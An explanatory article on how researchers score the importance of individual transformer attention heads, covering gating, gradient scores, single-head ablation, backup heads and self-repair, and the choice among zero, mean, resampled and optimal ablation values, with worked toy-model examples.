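# Scoring the importance of individual attention heads

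## What an attention head does and what it means for one to be important

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a transformer layer that move information from one place in a text to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Every transformer has many heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied open models with between 512 heads (Llama 3.2 1B, with 32 in each of 16 layers) and 1,920 (Qwen 2.5 14B).

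Some heads matter a great deal and many hardly matter at all. To tell them apart, researchers give each head an importance score. The several methods for computing this score differ in speed, but they also measure different things, so a head that looks vital by one measure can look useless by another.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which depends only on the token. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The feed-forward layers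 between the attention layers work on one position at a time, so only the attention heads carry information between positions.

A head does this in four steps.

1. From the residual stream vector at each position it computes three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v, by multiplying with three learned matrices.
2. For position i it takes the dot product of the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j within its view, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key. In a model that predicts the next token, the view covers position i and everything before it.
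3. A softmax turns these match scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.
4. The head multiplies rᵢ by an output matrix W, which brings it back to the length of the residual stream, and adds Wrᵢ to the stream at position i.

Suppose three positions have match scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax converts these to weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's weighted average is (0.76, 0.33), and most of that comes from the first position.

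The transformer is often described as stacking the rᵢ of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's rᵢ by its own block of the matrix and summing the results. Heads in one layer are therefore independent and additive, so it makes sense to talk about removing one of them. But the damage to the model's predictions from removing two heads need not equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because later layers compute from a stream that earlier heads have already changed, and the feed-forward layers are non-linear.

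"Head output" can mean rᵢ, the vector before the output matrix W is applied, or Wrᵢ, the vector after. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the term for rᵢ and calls Wrᵢ the head's contribution to the residual stream. The two can differ a lot in size because W can stretch or shrink rᵢ.

In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that recent language models commonly use faster variants. In grouped-query attention, which all six models of Bair and colleagues use, several heads share keys and values but keep separate queries. Removing a head from such a model means removing its output but keeping the shared keys and values, because the other heads in the group still use them.

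### Gates, losses and gradients

To remove a head without rebuilding the model, researchers multiply its output by a gate ξ. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote the output of an attention layer on input x as

Σₕ ξₕ · Attₕ(x)

where Attₕ(x) is the output of head h after the output matrix. A gate of 1 leaves the head intact and a gate of 0 removes it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, let the gate take any value in between, so that a head can fade out gradually. Some researchers put the gate before the output matrix. That makes no difference to the model, since W(ξr) = ξ(Wr).

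A loss measures how badly the model does, so lower is better. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 on the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Researchers also use measures for which higher is better, so damage to the model lowers them. Examples are accuracy and BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one.

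If the model's weights and the data stay fixed, the loss depends only on the gates. Its gradient is the list of slopes ∂L/∂ξ, one per head. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that gate moves a little and the others stay put. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, gives all the slopes in one backward pass through the model, so they take little compute. But the slope at ξ = 1 describes only the first small step towards closing the gate, and the loss may change at a quite different rate over the rest of the way to 0.

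### A model with five heads

A toy model with heads A to E makes the differences between scores easy to see. Let its loss be

L = 1 + 4(1 − ξA)(1 − ξB) + (1 − ξC) + 2(1 − ξD)² − 0.5(1 − ξE)

With every gate open, all the bracketed terms are zero and the loss is 1, which means a typical probability of about 37% on the right token. With every gate closed, the loss is 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 7.5, which means a typical probability of about 1 in 1,800.

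A and B are redundant with each other. Their shared term is a product, so it stays at zero as long as either gate is fully open, and it adds the full 4 to the loss only when both heads are removed. C works alone, because its term involves no other gate, and that term grows linearly as the gate closes. D also works alone, but its term grows nonlinearly. Closing its gate halfway raises the loss by only a quarter as much as closing it completely, and the first small movement away from 1 barely raises the loss at all. E is harmful, so the loss falls as its gate closes.

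Nobody can write down such a formula for a real model. The toy model has 2⁵ = 32 combinations of open and closed gates, few enough to check by hand. BERT, the 2018 language model used in many of the early experiments, has 144 heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, a 44-digit number. Real models still have redundant and harmful heads. Michel and colleagues found that most heads in BERT and in a translation model were redundant given the rest, and that removing certain heads improved the translations.

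### Three meanings of "important"

A head can be important in the sense that the model performs worse when only that head is removed. Bair and colleagues define importance this way, as the intact model's accuracy on a task minus its accuracy with the head's output set to zero. This is the right definition for someone about to delete exactly one head, but it doesn't account for backups. If two heads can substitute for each other, both look dispensable because each is tested with the other still in place.

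Importance can also mean a head's average contribution across many sets of other heads. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) averages the improvement in performance from opening a head's gate over all the orders in which heads could be added. A and B then each get credit in every set that lacks the other. However, the average includes badly damaged models that nobody would run. Held and Yang limit this by ignoring sets with fewer than half of the heads, which biases their estimates towards a mostly complete network.

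A head may also be considered important if it belongs to the best small set of heads. Li and colleagues fix a number K, then look for K heads with which the model still performs well. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found that 10 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. They kept training the encoder while the gates that remove heads closed, so the remaining ten could have learned to do some of what the others had done. The result is therefore better evidence of how few heads a retrained model needs than of how many the original model was using.

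Whether a head belongs in a set depends on which other heads are in it. A good small set for the toy model includes only one of A and B, because the two are interchangeable and having both adds nothing. The choice between them is arbitrary. Something similar happens in real models. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted gates to four Llama 3 models, ten times for each task with different random seeds. On a syntax task in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but only 1.2% did in all ten. They conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, with little overlap. Results were more consistent on mathematics, where 38.3% of that model's heads were helpful in every run.

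The heads a model needs for a task may not be enough to perform it on their own. Bair and colleagues found groups of five heads whose removal lowered the model's score on a standard benchmark by up to 60 percentage points. In preliminary experiments, they instead kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly.

### Signed and unsigned scores

A signed score separates helpful heads from harmful ones, whereas an unsigned score measures only how strongly a head affects the model, so it can rank a harmful head like E alongside useful ones. Held and Yang wanted to find heads that hurt a multilingual model in particular languages, and they rejected gradient size as a measure because the loss is sensitive to the removal of both harmful and beneficial heads. Nam and colleagues give each head three scores, for facilitating the task, interfering with it and being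 irrelevant to it.

A decent argument for dropping the sign is that a head's effects on different inputs can cancel. A head that lowers the loss by 1 on half of the inputs and raises it by 1 on the other half has a signed average of 0, the same as a head that does nothing, but its average absolute value is 1. Michel and colleagues called the absolute value crucial for this reason. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) also drops the sign, using an absolute gradient score to capture the magnitude of a head's influence whatever its direction.

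The sign of a score can also be unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to find circuits, the sets of model components and connections responsible for a behaviour. One team found that a connection could score positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, so it recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded the connections whose sign kept changing. Sign conventions also differ between papers, which matters when comparing their results. Bair and colleagues estimate importance with a regression in which the most important heads have the most *negative* coefficients.

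### One task or all text

A head's score depends on the data used to compute it. Measuring loss on a broad sample of text can put different heads at the top than measuring accuracy on one task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues removed the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0. They also describe universal heads, which matter across tasks. Removing one such head from the second layer of the same model lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks.

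A score computed on mathematics alone would rank that universal head above every mathematics head. Only a measurement on unrelated tasks can distinguish the two. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made such measurements on circuits of heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Removing one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits did. The components that the circuits shared were mostly feed-forward blocks, so the finding is weaker evidence about heads.

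### Comparing one ranking with another

Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the heads. Spearman's ρ replaces each score by its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of heads and d is the difference between a head's two ranks. If one score ranks five heads 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and values near 0 mean they have no relation.

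ρ gives as much weight to the order of heads at the bottom, which may be mostly noise, as to the order at the top. Researchers who care about the top therefore compare top sets by their overlap, also called the Jaccard index: the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share five heads have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) compares top-ten lists in this way. How impressive a given overlap is depends on the size of the lists. Two random halves of BERT's 144 heads share about 36 heads and already reach 0.33, whereas two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads usually share none. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) accordingly tests each overlap against pairs of random sets.

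Both measures can be low even for methods meant to find the same thing. When Li and Subramani scored the same components with two attribution methods, ρ averaged 0.36 and the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.23.

To test a score with a pruning curve, researchers remove heads in order, lowest score first, and plot the model's performance against the number removed. The better the score, the longer the curve stays flat. Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10% and could take out about 20% of the heads in their translation model, and 40% in BERT, before performance dropped noticeably. Because many heads are missing at once, the curve also shows when heads back each other up, which removing one head at a time does not. If heads A and B are backups for each other and a score ranks both lowest, removing the first has no effect, but then removing the second raises the loss by 4.

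*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, condenses a curve of this kind into a single number. For each circuit size, it computes f, the share of the intact model's performance that the circuit recovers, with 0 for a model stripped of all components and 1 for the intact model. The same ratio can exceed 1 when applied to the toy model's loss. Keeping A to D and dropping E gives a loss of 0.5, so f = (7.5 − 0.5)/(7.5 − 1), or about 1.08. Whether a value above 1 is good depends on the purpose, so *MIB* reports two areas. The area under f rewards circuits that perform well, while the area between f and 1 penalises any departure from the intact model's behaviour, including improvements.

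*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance from 1 penalizes methods for correctly detecting harmful components, because ranking by absolute score adds those components to the circuit, where they lower f. The objection is sound for small sets. In the toy model, keeping only E gives a loss of 8, which is worse than the loss of 7.5 with no heads.

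## Removing one head at a time

The plainest way to score a head is to take it out and see how much worse the model does. In terms of gates, the single-head ablation effect of head h is

Δₕ = L(ξₕ = 0, all other gates at 1) − L(all gates at 1)

A positive Δₕ means that the head was helping. For metrics where higher is better, such as accuracy or BLEU, the subtraction is reversed. Ablation means replacing a head's output with something that lacks its normal information. Closing the gate replaces the output with zeros. Averages and outputs from other inputs are also common replacements, and the choice can change the result.

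Removing one head at a time takes one run through the evaluation data per head, plus one for the intact model. That makes 145 runs for BERT and 1,921 for Qwen 2.5 14B. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) carried out more than 50,000 head ablations on models at different stages of training. These ablations took far more compute than any of their other measurements, and they ran them only on their small models.

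Gradients take much less compute, but they only predict the effect of removing a head, whereas ablation removes the head and measures the effect. Researchers therefore usually check scores that need less compute against ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard for evidence about a network's internals, but the paper's own results became one of the main reasons to doubt that it should be.

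### The 2019 experiment

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from two models. The first translated English into French and had 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the English. With all its heads, it scored 36.05 BLEU. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and half of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain 0.24. The second model was BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the removals from BERT also changed its accuracy little, and some improved it.

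With 96 tests at p < 0.01, chance alone should produce about one false positive. Eight is well above that, though any one of them could still be spurious. When Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on test sets from other domains, the effects correlated with the original ones at more than 0.5, so they carried over to some extent.

These heads are redundant only given the rest of the model. In the first encoder layer, the losses from removing each of the sixteen heads on its own add up to 0.40 BLEU. Removing fifteen of them together, and keeping the one that worked best alone, lowered the score by 1.31 BLEU. Doing the same in the last layer of the heads that connect the French side to the English side lowered it by 13.56.

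### Why a score near zero does not prove a head idle

The toy model shows how this can happen. The first column of numbers below gives the effect of removing each head on its own, and the second gives the effect of removing it when A is already gone.

| Head | Effect with all other heads in place | Effect with A already removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
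| E | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Heads A and B each score 0 when removed alone, but removing both raises the loss by 4. This accounts for the whole difference between the sum of the five single-head effects, which is 2.5, and the 6.5 increase in loss from closing every gate. A sixth head that did nothing would also score 0, so it would be indistinguishable from A in the first column.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. They differ only once the head that the backup stands in for is removed, so measuring the intact model more carefully would not help. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much its effect grows after a chosen set of heads is removed, which in the table is the second column minus the first. They measure the effect as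 the size of the change in the model's output distribution, not the change in loss. This method takes two runs per head instead of one and requires knowing which heads to remove first.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied real case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, unfinished sentences that name two people and then have one of them hand something over. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before the final softmax.

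Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little had begun to copy the name instead. Wang and colleagues called these heads "backup name movers".

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal and found a somewhat larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. Removing the three name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their normal values so that the backups could not respond. This caused a further drop of 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups compensate for part of the loss.

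Single-head ablation is poor at finding these backups. Given a backup and another head chosen at random, the ablation effect ranks the backup higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The conditional score does so 94% of the time, but this result comes from a circuit in which researchers already knew which heads to remove first. On twelve test cases covering four kinds of head, the conditional score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

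### Total and direct effects

The effect of ablating a single head is what causal analysis calls a total effect, because everything downstream can change in response. A direct effect is measured with every other component held at its value in the intact model, so that only the head's own contribution to the final vector changes.

One forward pass is enough to compute every head's direct effect on a token's logit. The logit is the dot product of the final residual stream vector, rescaled to a standard length, with a vector belonging to that token. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, each head's direct effect is the dot product of its own contribution with the same token vector, divided by the factor used to rescale the final vector.

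Papers define a head's "direct" effect differently. McGrath and colleagues hold everything else fixed, while Wang and colleagues let the head's influence pass through later feed-forward layers but not through later heads. Their figures therefore measure slightly different quantities.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the direct effect of removing a component was larger than the total effect, because something downstream compensated for the removal. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a component should also break whatever depends on it. This was true in early layers, where total effects were large and there were almost no direct ones.

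Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn that difference into a measure:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A head with a large direct effect may therefore not have a large total effect. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) scored the heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection attacks by direct effect, weighted by the size of each head's contribution. When they removed the six heads that scored highest for attack detection, F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell by only 0.014. They suspect compensation but did not test for it.

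### How much later layers make up

McGrath and colleagues named compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they replaced a middle layer's output, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit and lowered it less after the replacement. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes, almost all of it through the feed-forward layers.

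Dropout, which switches off random units during training, cannot be the general explanation for backups, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout.

The 70% figure describes whole layers and shouldn't be applied to single heads. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from models including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied enormously between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda gave up on a single percentage for self-repair because ratios of such noisy numbers take extreme values.

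Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron at all. Before computing logits, the model divides the final vector by a scale factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, which gives a smaller factor S′ and amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If a token has a logit of 10, the head directly supplies 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

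Compensation also occurs in newer models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reports self-repair among attention scores, the match scores that enter the softmax, in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Compensation can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one of the three name movers grew steadily with further training on the name task, then shifted abruptly.

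Removal does not always uncover a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for a second circuit after removing the first, and recovered almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### Reaction or standing counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already respond to the strength of an earlier signal in the intact model, and that removing a head only moves that signal to a value where the response becomes visible. On this account, the word "repair" is misleading because it suggests that the network reacts to damage.

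They tested this by reducing the signal in steps instead of deleting it. In GPT-2 small, they gradually moved the outputs of two name movers from their normal values to their values on a matched prompt with the two names exchanged. Ten of the known name-task heads are in later layers, where the change can affect them. In seven of these, the contribution to the right answer rose nearly linearly as the name movers' signal fell. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), which writes against the right name in the intact model, had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest.

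This kind of response is enough to produce a dormant backup, without any part of the network having to detect that a head is missing. Suppose head P adds 1 to a logit, and a later head Q adds 0.7 minus 0.7 times P's output. In the intact model Q adds 0, so removing Q doesn't change the logit. Removing P lowers the logit by only 0.3, because Q then adds 0.7. Removing both lowers it by 1.

The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than a linear one. Ahmad and colleagues tested their fitted lines at strengths between those used for fitting, and on a separate true-or-false task a curve predicted these points better. Their results also come from only ten heads in one small model. But Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backup heads respond more strongly as more name movers are removed, which fits a gradual response better than an all-or-nothing one.

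In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect between whole layers without using ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's reversal grew or shrank roughly in proportion. GPT-2 showed no such pattern between adjacent layers, so this effect cannot explain that model's backup name movers.

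Estimates of how much rescaling contributes differ. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% of the responses they examined on the true-or-false task, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues exchanged a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector as deletion tends to. Gong and colleagues deleted heads and found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth when they held the scale factor fixed.

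This dispute affects how to read a low score. If other components start compensating only after a head is removed, the ablation effect understates what the head was doing before. If they were already offsetting part of P's effect in the intact model, P's score of 0.3 accurately measures its net contribution there. The second reading seems better supported to me for the name movers, but under either reading, 0.3 is not a good guide to what happens when Q is removed too.

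### Freezing the attention patterns

A removed head can affect later heads in two ways. It can change what they carry, through their values, or where they attend, through their queries and keys. Olsson and colleagues separate the two by zeroing a head in either of two ways. In a full ablation, they run the model with the head's output set to zero and let everything later respond. The pattern-preserving version takes two steps:

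1. Run the intact model and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the saved weights.

The second method misses any effect a head has by changing where other heads attend. For example, an induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Where it attends depends on an earlier head that marks each position with the token before it. With the attention patterns frozen, removing the earlier head does not change where the induction head attends, so an earlier head that does nothing else would score close to zero, though it would score higher under a full ablation.

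Freezing attention patterns also blocks any compensation that works by redirecting attention, which may be a large part of the compensation in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the name movers write in with the weights the ten later heads read through. The match with a head's query weights correlated at 0.82 with the strength of that head's response, while the matches with key and value weights showed no significant relation. A name mover's frozen-pattern score should therefore be closer to its direct effect than its full-ablation score is, although none of these studies reports that comparison.

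### How many examples it takes

An ablation effect is an average over examples, and small effects drown easily in the variation between them. Let s be the standard deviation of the effect from one example to the next. With n independent examples, the standard error of the average is s/√n. Telling an effect of size δ from zero at the usual 95% level then takes roughly

n = (1.96 s/δ)²

With s = 0.5, an effect of 0.05 needs about 400 examples and an effect of 0.01 about 9,600. Comparing two heads works the same way, with δ as the gap between their effects and s as the standard deviation of the per-example gap. It is better to use the same examples for both heads, because the variation they share then cancels.

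On the name task, Ahmad and colleagues measured each head's response on 300 pairs of prompts per step. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 had slopes of −0.0175 and −0.0120, with standard errors of about 0.007 each. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.0055 has a standard error of 0.010, which is too large to tell which head responds more. Telling them apart would take about 13 times as many pairs, or 3,800. The same arithmetic applies to removal effects.

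Three problems make ablation rankings less reliable in practice. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so a million tokens contain far fewer than a million independent examples. Replacing a head's output with one from a random other input also adds noise, which is why McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements per prompt. Finally, large models have so many heads that some will pass a significance test by chance. At p < 0.01, a model with 1,920 heads that have no effect would still produce about 19 "significant" ones. The order of the lower half of a ranking can therefore mean very little, even when the top is reliable.

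### Whether removal is the ground truth

Besides compensation and noise, Rushing and Nanda give another reason not to treat ablation as the truth about a head, which is that it can put a network into states that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. Replacing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M with zeros sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the rescaling of the final vector could have caused this. Rushing and Nanda also raise the more basic question of whether a head is important or irrelevant if it has a large direct effect but the network compensates completely for its loss.

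The best reply is that ablation gives the exact change in this measure, on these data, when this replacement takes the place of the head's output and the rest of the network is left to respond. Compensation is part of that change, so it should count both when deciding whether to delete a single head and when testing a gradient score meant to estimate the change. In the toy model, head D has a slope of 0 at the intact model but a removal effect of 2, so the slope wrongly predicts that removing D would have no effect.

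Rushing and Nanda offer a second defence for people who only want to find the important heads. Importance is so unevenly distributed that an important head can lose much of its measured effect and still score far above the rest, so mistakes should mostly involve borderline heads. This is reasonable where repair is partial, but it fails for the name movers and their backups, where the missed heads are central to the task.

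The reply also doesn't justify using single-head effects to choose many heads to remove at once. Michel and colleagues got a better pruning order from gradients than from their ablation results. In the toy model, a pruning order based on single-head effects would remove E, A and B first, including both heads in the redundant pair.

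## What to put in place of a removed head: zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

The value that replaces a removed head's output can change which of two heads ranks as more important, even on the same data. The five-head toy model can't show this because its loss depends only on the gates, not on the heads' outputs.

### Six replacements

Let h(x) be a head's output on input x, M(x) the intact model's prediction, and M(x, a) the prediction when the vector a replaces h(x). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets out the common replacements. In the table, X′ is an input drawn at random from reference data, E is the average over such draws, and π(x) is a version of x without the detail that the task depends on.

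| Ablation | Replacement a | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No data |
| Mean | E[h(X′)] | Reference inputs |
| Resample | h(X′) | Reference inputs, and several draws to reduce noise |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)) | A matched partner for every input |
| Counterfactual mean | E[h(π(X′))] | A set of such partners |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest average loss | Reference inputs and a training run for each head |

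The gate from the toy model generalises to ξh(x) + (1 − ξ)a, which gives the head's normal output h(x) at ξ = 1 and the replacement a at ξ = 0. Gradient scores and learned gates can therefore use replacements other than zero.

Researchers have to design the partner π(x) for each task. In the name task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues replaced the names in each prompt with random other names. In another task, the model should continue prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The usual partner for these prompts has a first year ending in 01, so almost any two digits would be a valid answer.

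The optimal constant is

a* = argminₐ E[ℓ(M(X, a), M(X))]

where X is a random input from the task and ℓ measures how far the altered prediction is from the intact one. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the intact model gives to a token and q is the probability after ablation. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The resulting score is unsigned, but each input supplies a whole distribution to compare with, whereas a text supplies only one correct next token.

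No formula gives the optimal constant a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may not reach the true minimum, so their figures are upper limits on it. They replace the head's output before it is multiplied by the output matrix W. A constant inserted after W could write in directions that the head cannot.

Several smaller decisions also affect the results. Li and Janson leave the first token position untouched under zero ablation, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and so carries no information about the input, and heads often attend to it when no other position is relevant. For mean ablation, they compute a separate average for each position from 20,000 prompts. Beyond the length of the shortest prompt, they use one pooled average, because separate averages at late positions would come from only the few longest prompts and could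 reveal which prompt the model is processing.

### Two heads that change places

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two heads' outputs. Head 1 outputs 9 or 11 (mean 10) and head 2 outputs −3 or 3 (mean 0), with both values equally likely for each head. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated and intact model outputs.

Zeroing head 1 changes the output by 9 or 11, so the loss, which is the average squared change, is (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Replacing the head with its mean of 10 always changes the output by 1, so the loss is 1. A resampled value equals the original half the time and differs from it by 2 otherwise, so the loss is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. For head 2, the loss is 9 with zeroing, 9 with the mean and 18 with resampling.

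| Ablation | Head 1 | Head 2 | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9 | μ² + σ² |
| Mean | 1 | 9 | σ² |
| Resample | 2 | 18 | 2σ² |
| Optimal | 1 | 9 | σ² |

Here μ is the mean of a head's output and σ is its standard deviation. Zero ablation ranks head 1 as far more important, while mean, resample and optimal ablation rank head 2 higher. Head 1 mostly adds a constant 10, which contains no information about the input, but the model's output would be badly wrong without it. Head 2 adds zero on average, but its output varies more between inputs.

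Counterfactual ablation can give another answer, depending on the partner input. If the partner input flips head 2 from 3 to −3 and leaves head 1 unchanged, the effects are 0 for head 1 and 36 for head 2. If it flips only head 1, the effects are 4 for head 1 and 0 for head 2.

The optimal constant equals the mean in this example because the loss is a squared distance and the output is linear in each head. Li and Janson prove this for any model that is linear in the head's output, provided that the multiplier doesn't depend on that output. Otherwise the mean can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a later component squares head 2's output. The intact result is always 9, so optimal ablation, which can fix the head at 3, and resample ablation both give a loss of 0. The mean is 0, which the head never writes, and using it gives a loss of 81. Mean ablation would then rank the head as vital, even though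 its variation makes no difference to the model.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson argue that a replacement value can damage a prediction in two ways. The first, deletion, removes the head's information about the particular input. The second, which they call "spoofing", adds misleading information. The model may then treat the input as though it were a different one, or the new value may conflict with the outputs of other components and lead to internal states that never occurred in training.

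They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible model should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component's value comes from the other input, the model confidently gives the wrong label. In their version the model is completely certain, so the wrong label gives an infinite loss. With a model that is 99% certain, the KL divergence is 0.64 for the even split and 4.5 for the wrong label. Resampling picks the wrong input half of the time, so its average KL divergence is 2.25, about three and a half times that of only removing the information.

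Li and Janson find the common objection that ablation puts a network into unnatural states too broad. The values inside a network nearly determine one another, so almost any change to one of them produces a combination that never occurs naturally. Such a change is harmless if later components respond to the new value as they would to the old one. The objection also misses some real damage, since every value that resampling inserts in the classifier is normal but still misleads the model.

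### Why a fitted constant does the least damage

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a head's output with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Li and Janson call this total ablation and prove that no total ablation gives a lower average loss than optimal ablation.

1. Let A be the replacement. It may be random, as in resampling, but it is independent of the input X.
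2. For a fixed value a, let g(a) be the average loss over inputs when a is the replacement. Because A is independent of X, learning that A happened to equal a says nothing about which inputs occur. The average loss given A = a is therefore g(a).
3. The total loss is the average of g(A) over the possible values of A.
4. By definition, g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is itself at least g(a*).

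The second step fails without independence. The theorem doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement, h(π(x)), depends on x, and it can do less damage than the best constant. In the extreme case, the replacement equals h(x) itself and does no damage.

Li and Janson conclude from this theorem that if two replacements both remove all the information the head carried about the input, and one does more harm, the extra harm cannot come from the missing information. In their view, the 100 extra points that zero ablation gives head 1 in the two-head example are an artefact of the replacement, not part of the head's importance.

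That follows if importance means information about the input, but not for someone who plans to delete head 1, which would remove the constant 10 along with the rest of its output. The theorem also concerns the size of each effect and doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Optimal ablation never raises a head's score, but it may lower some scores far more than others.

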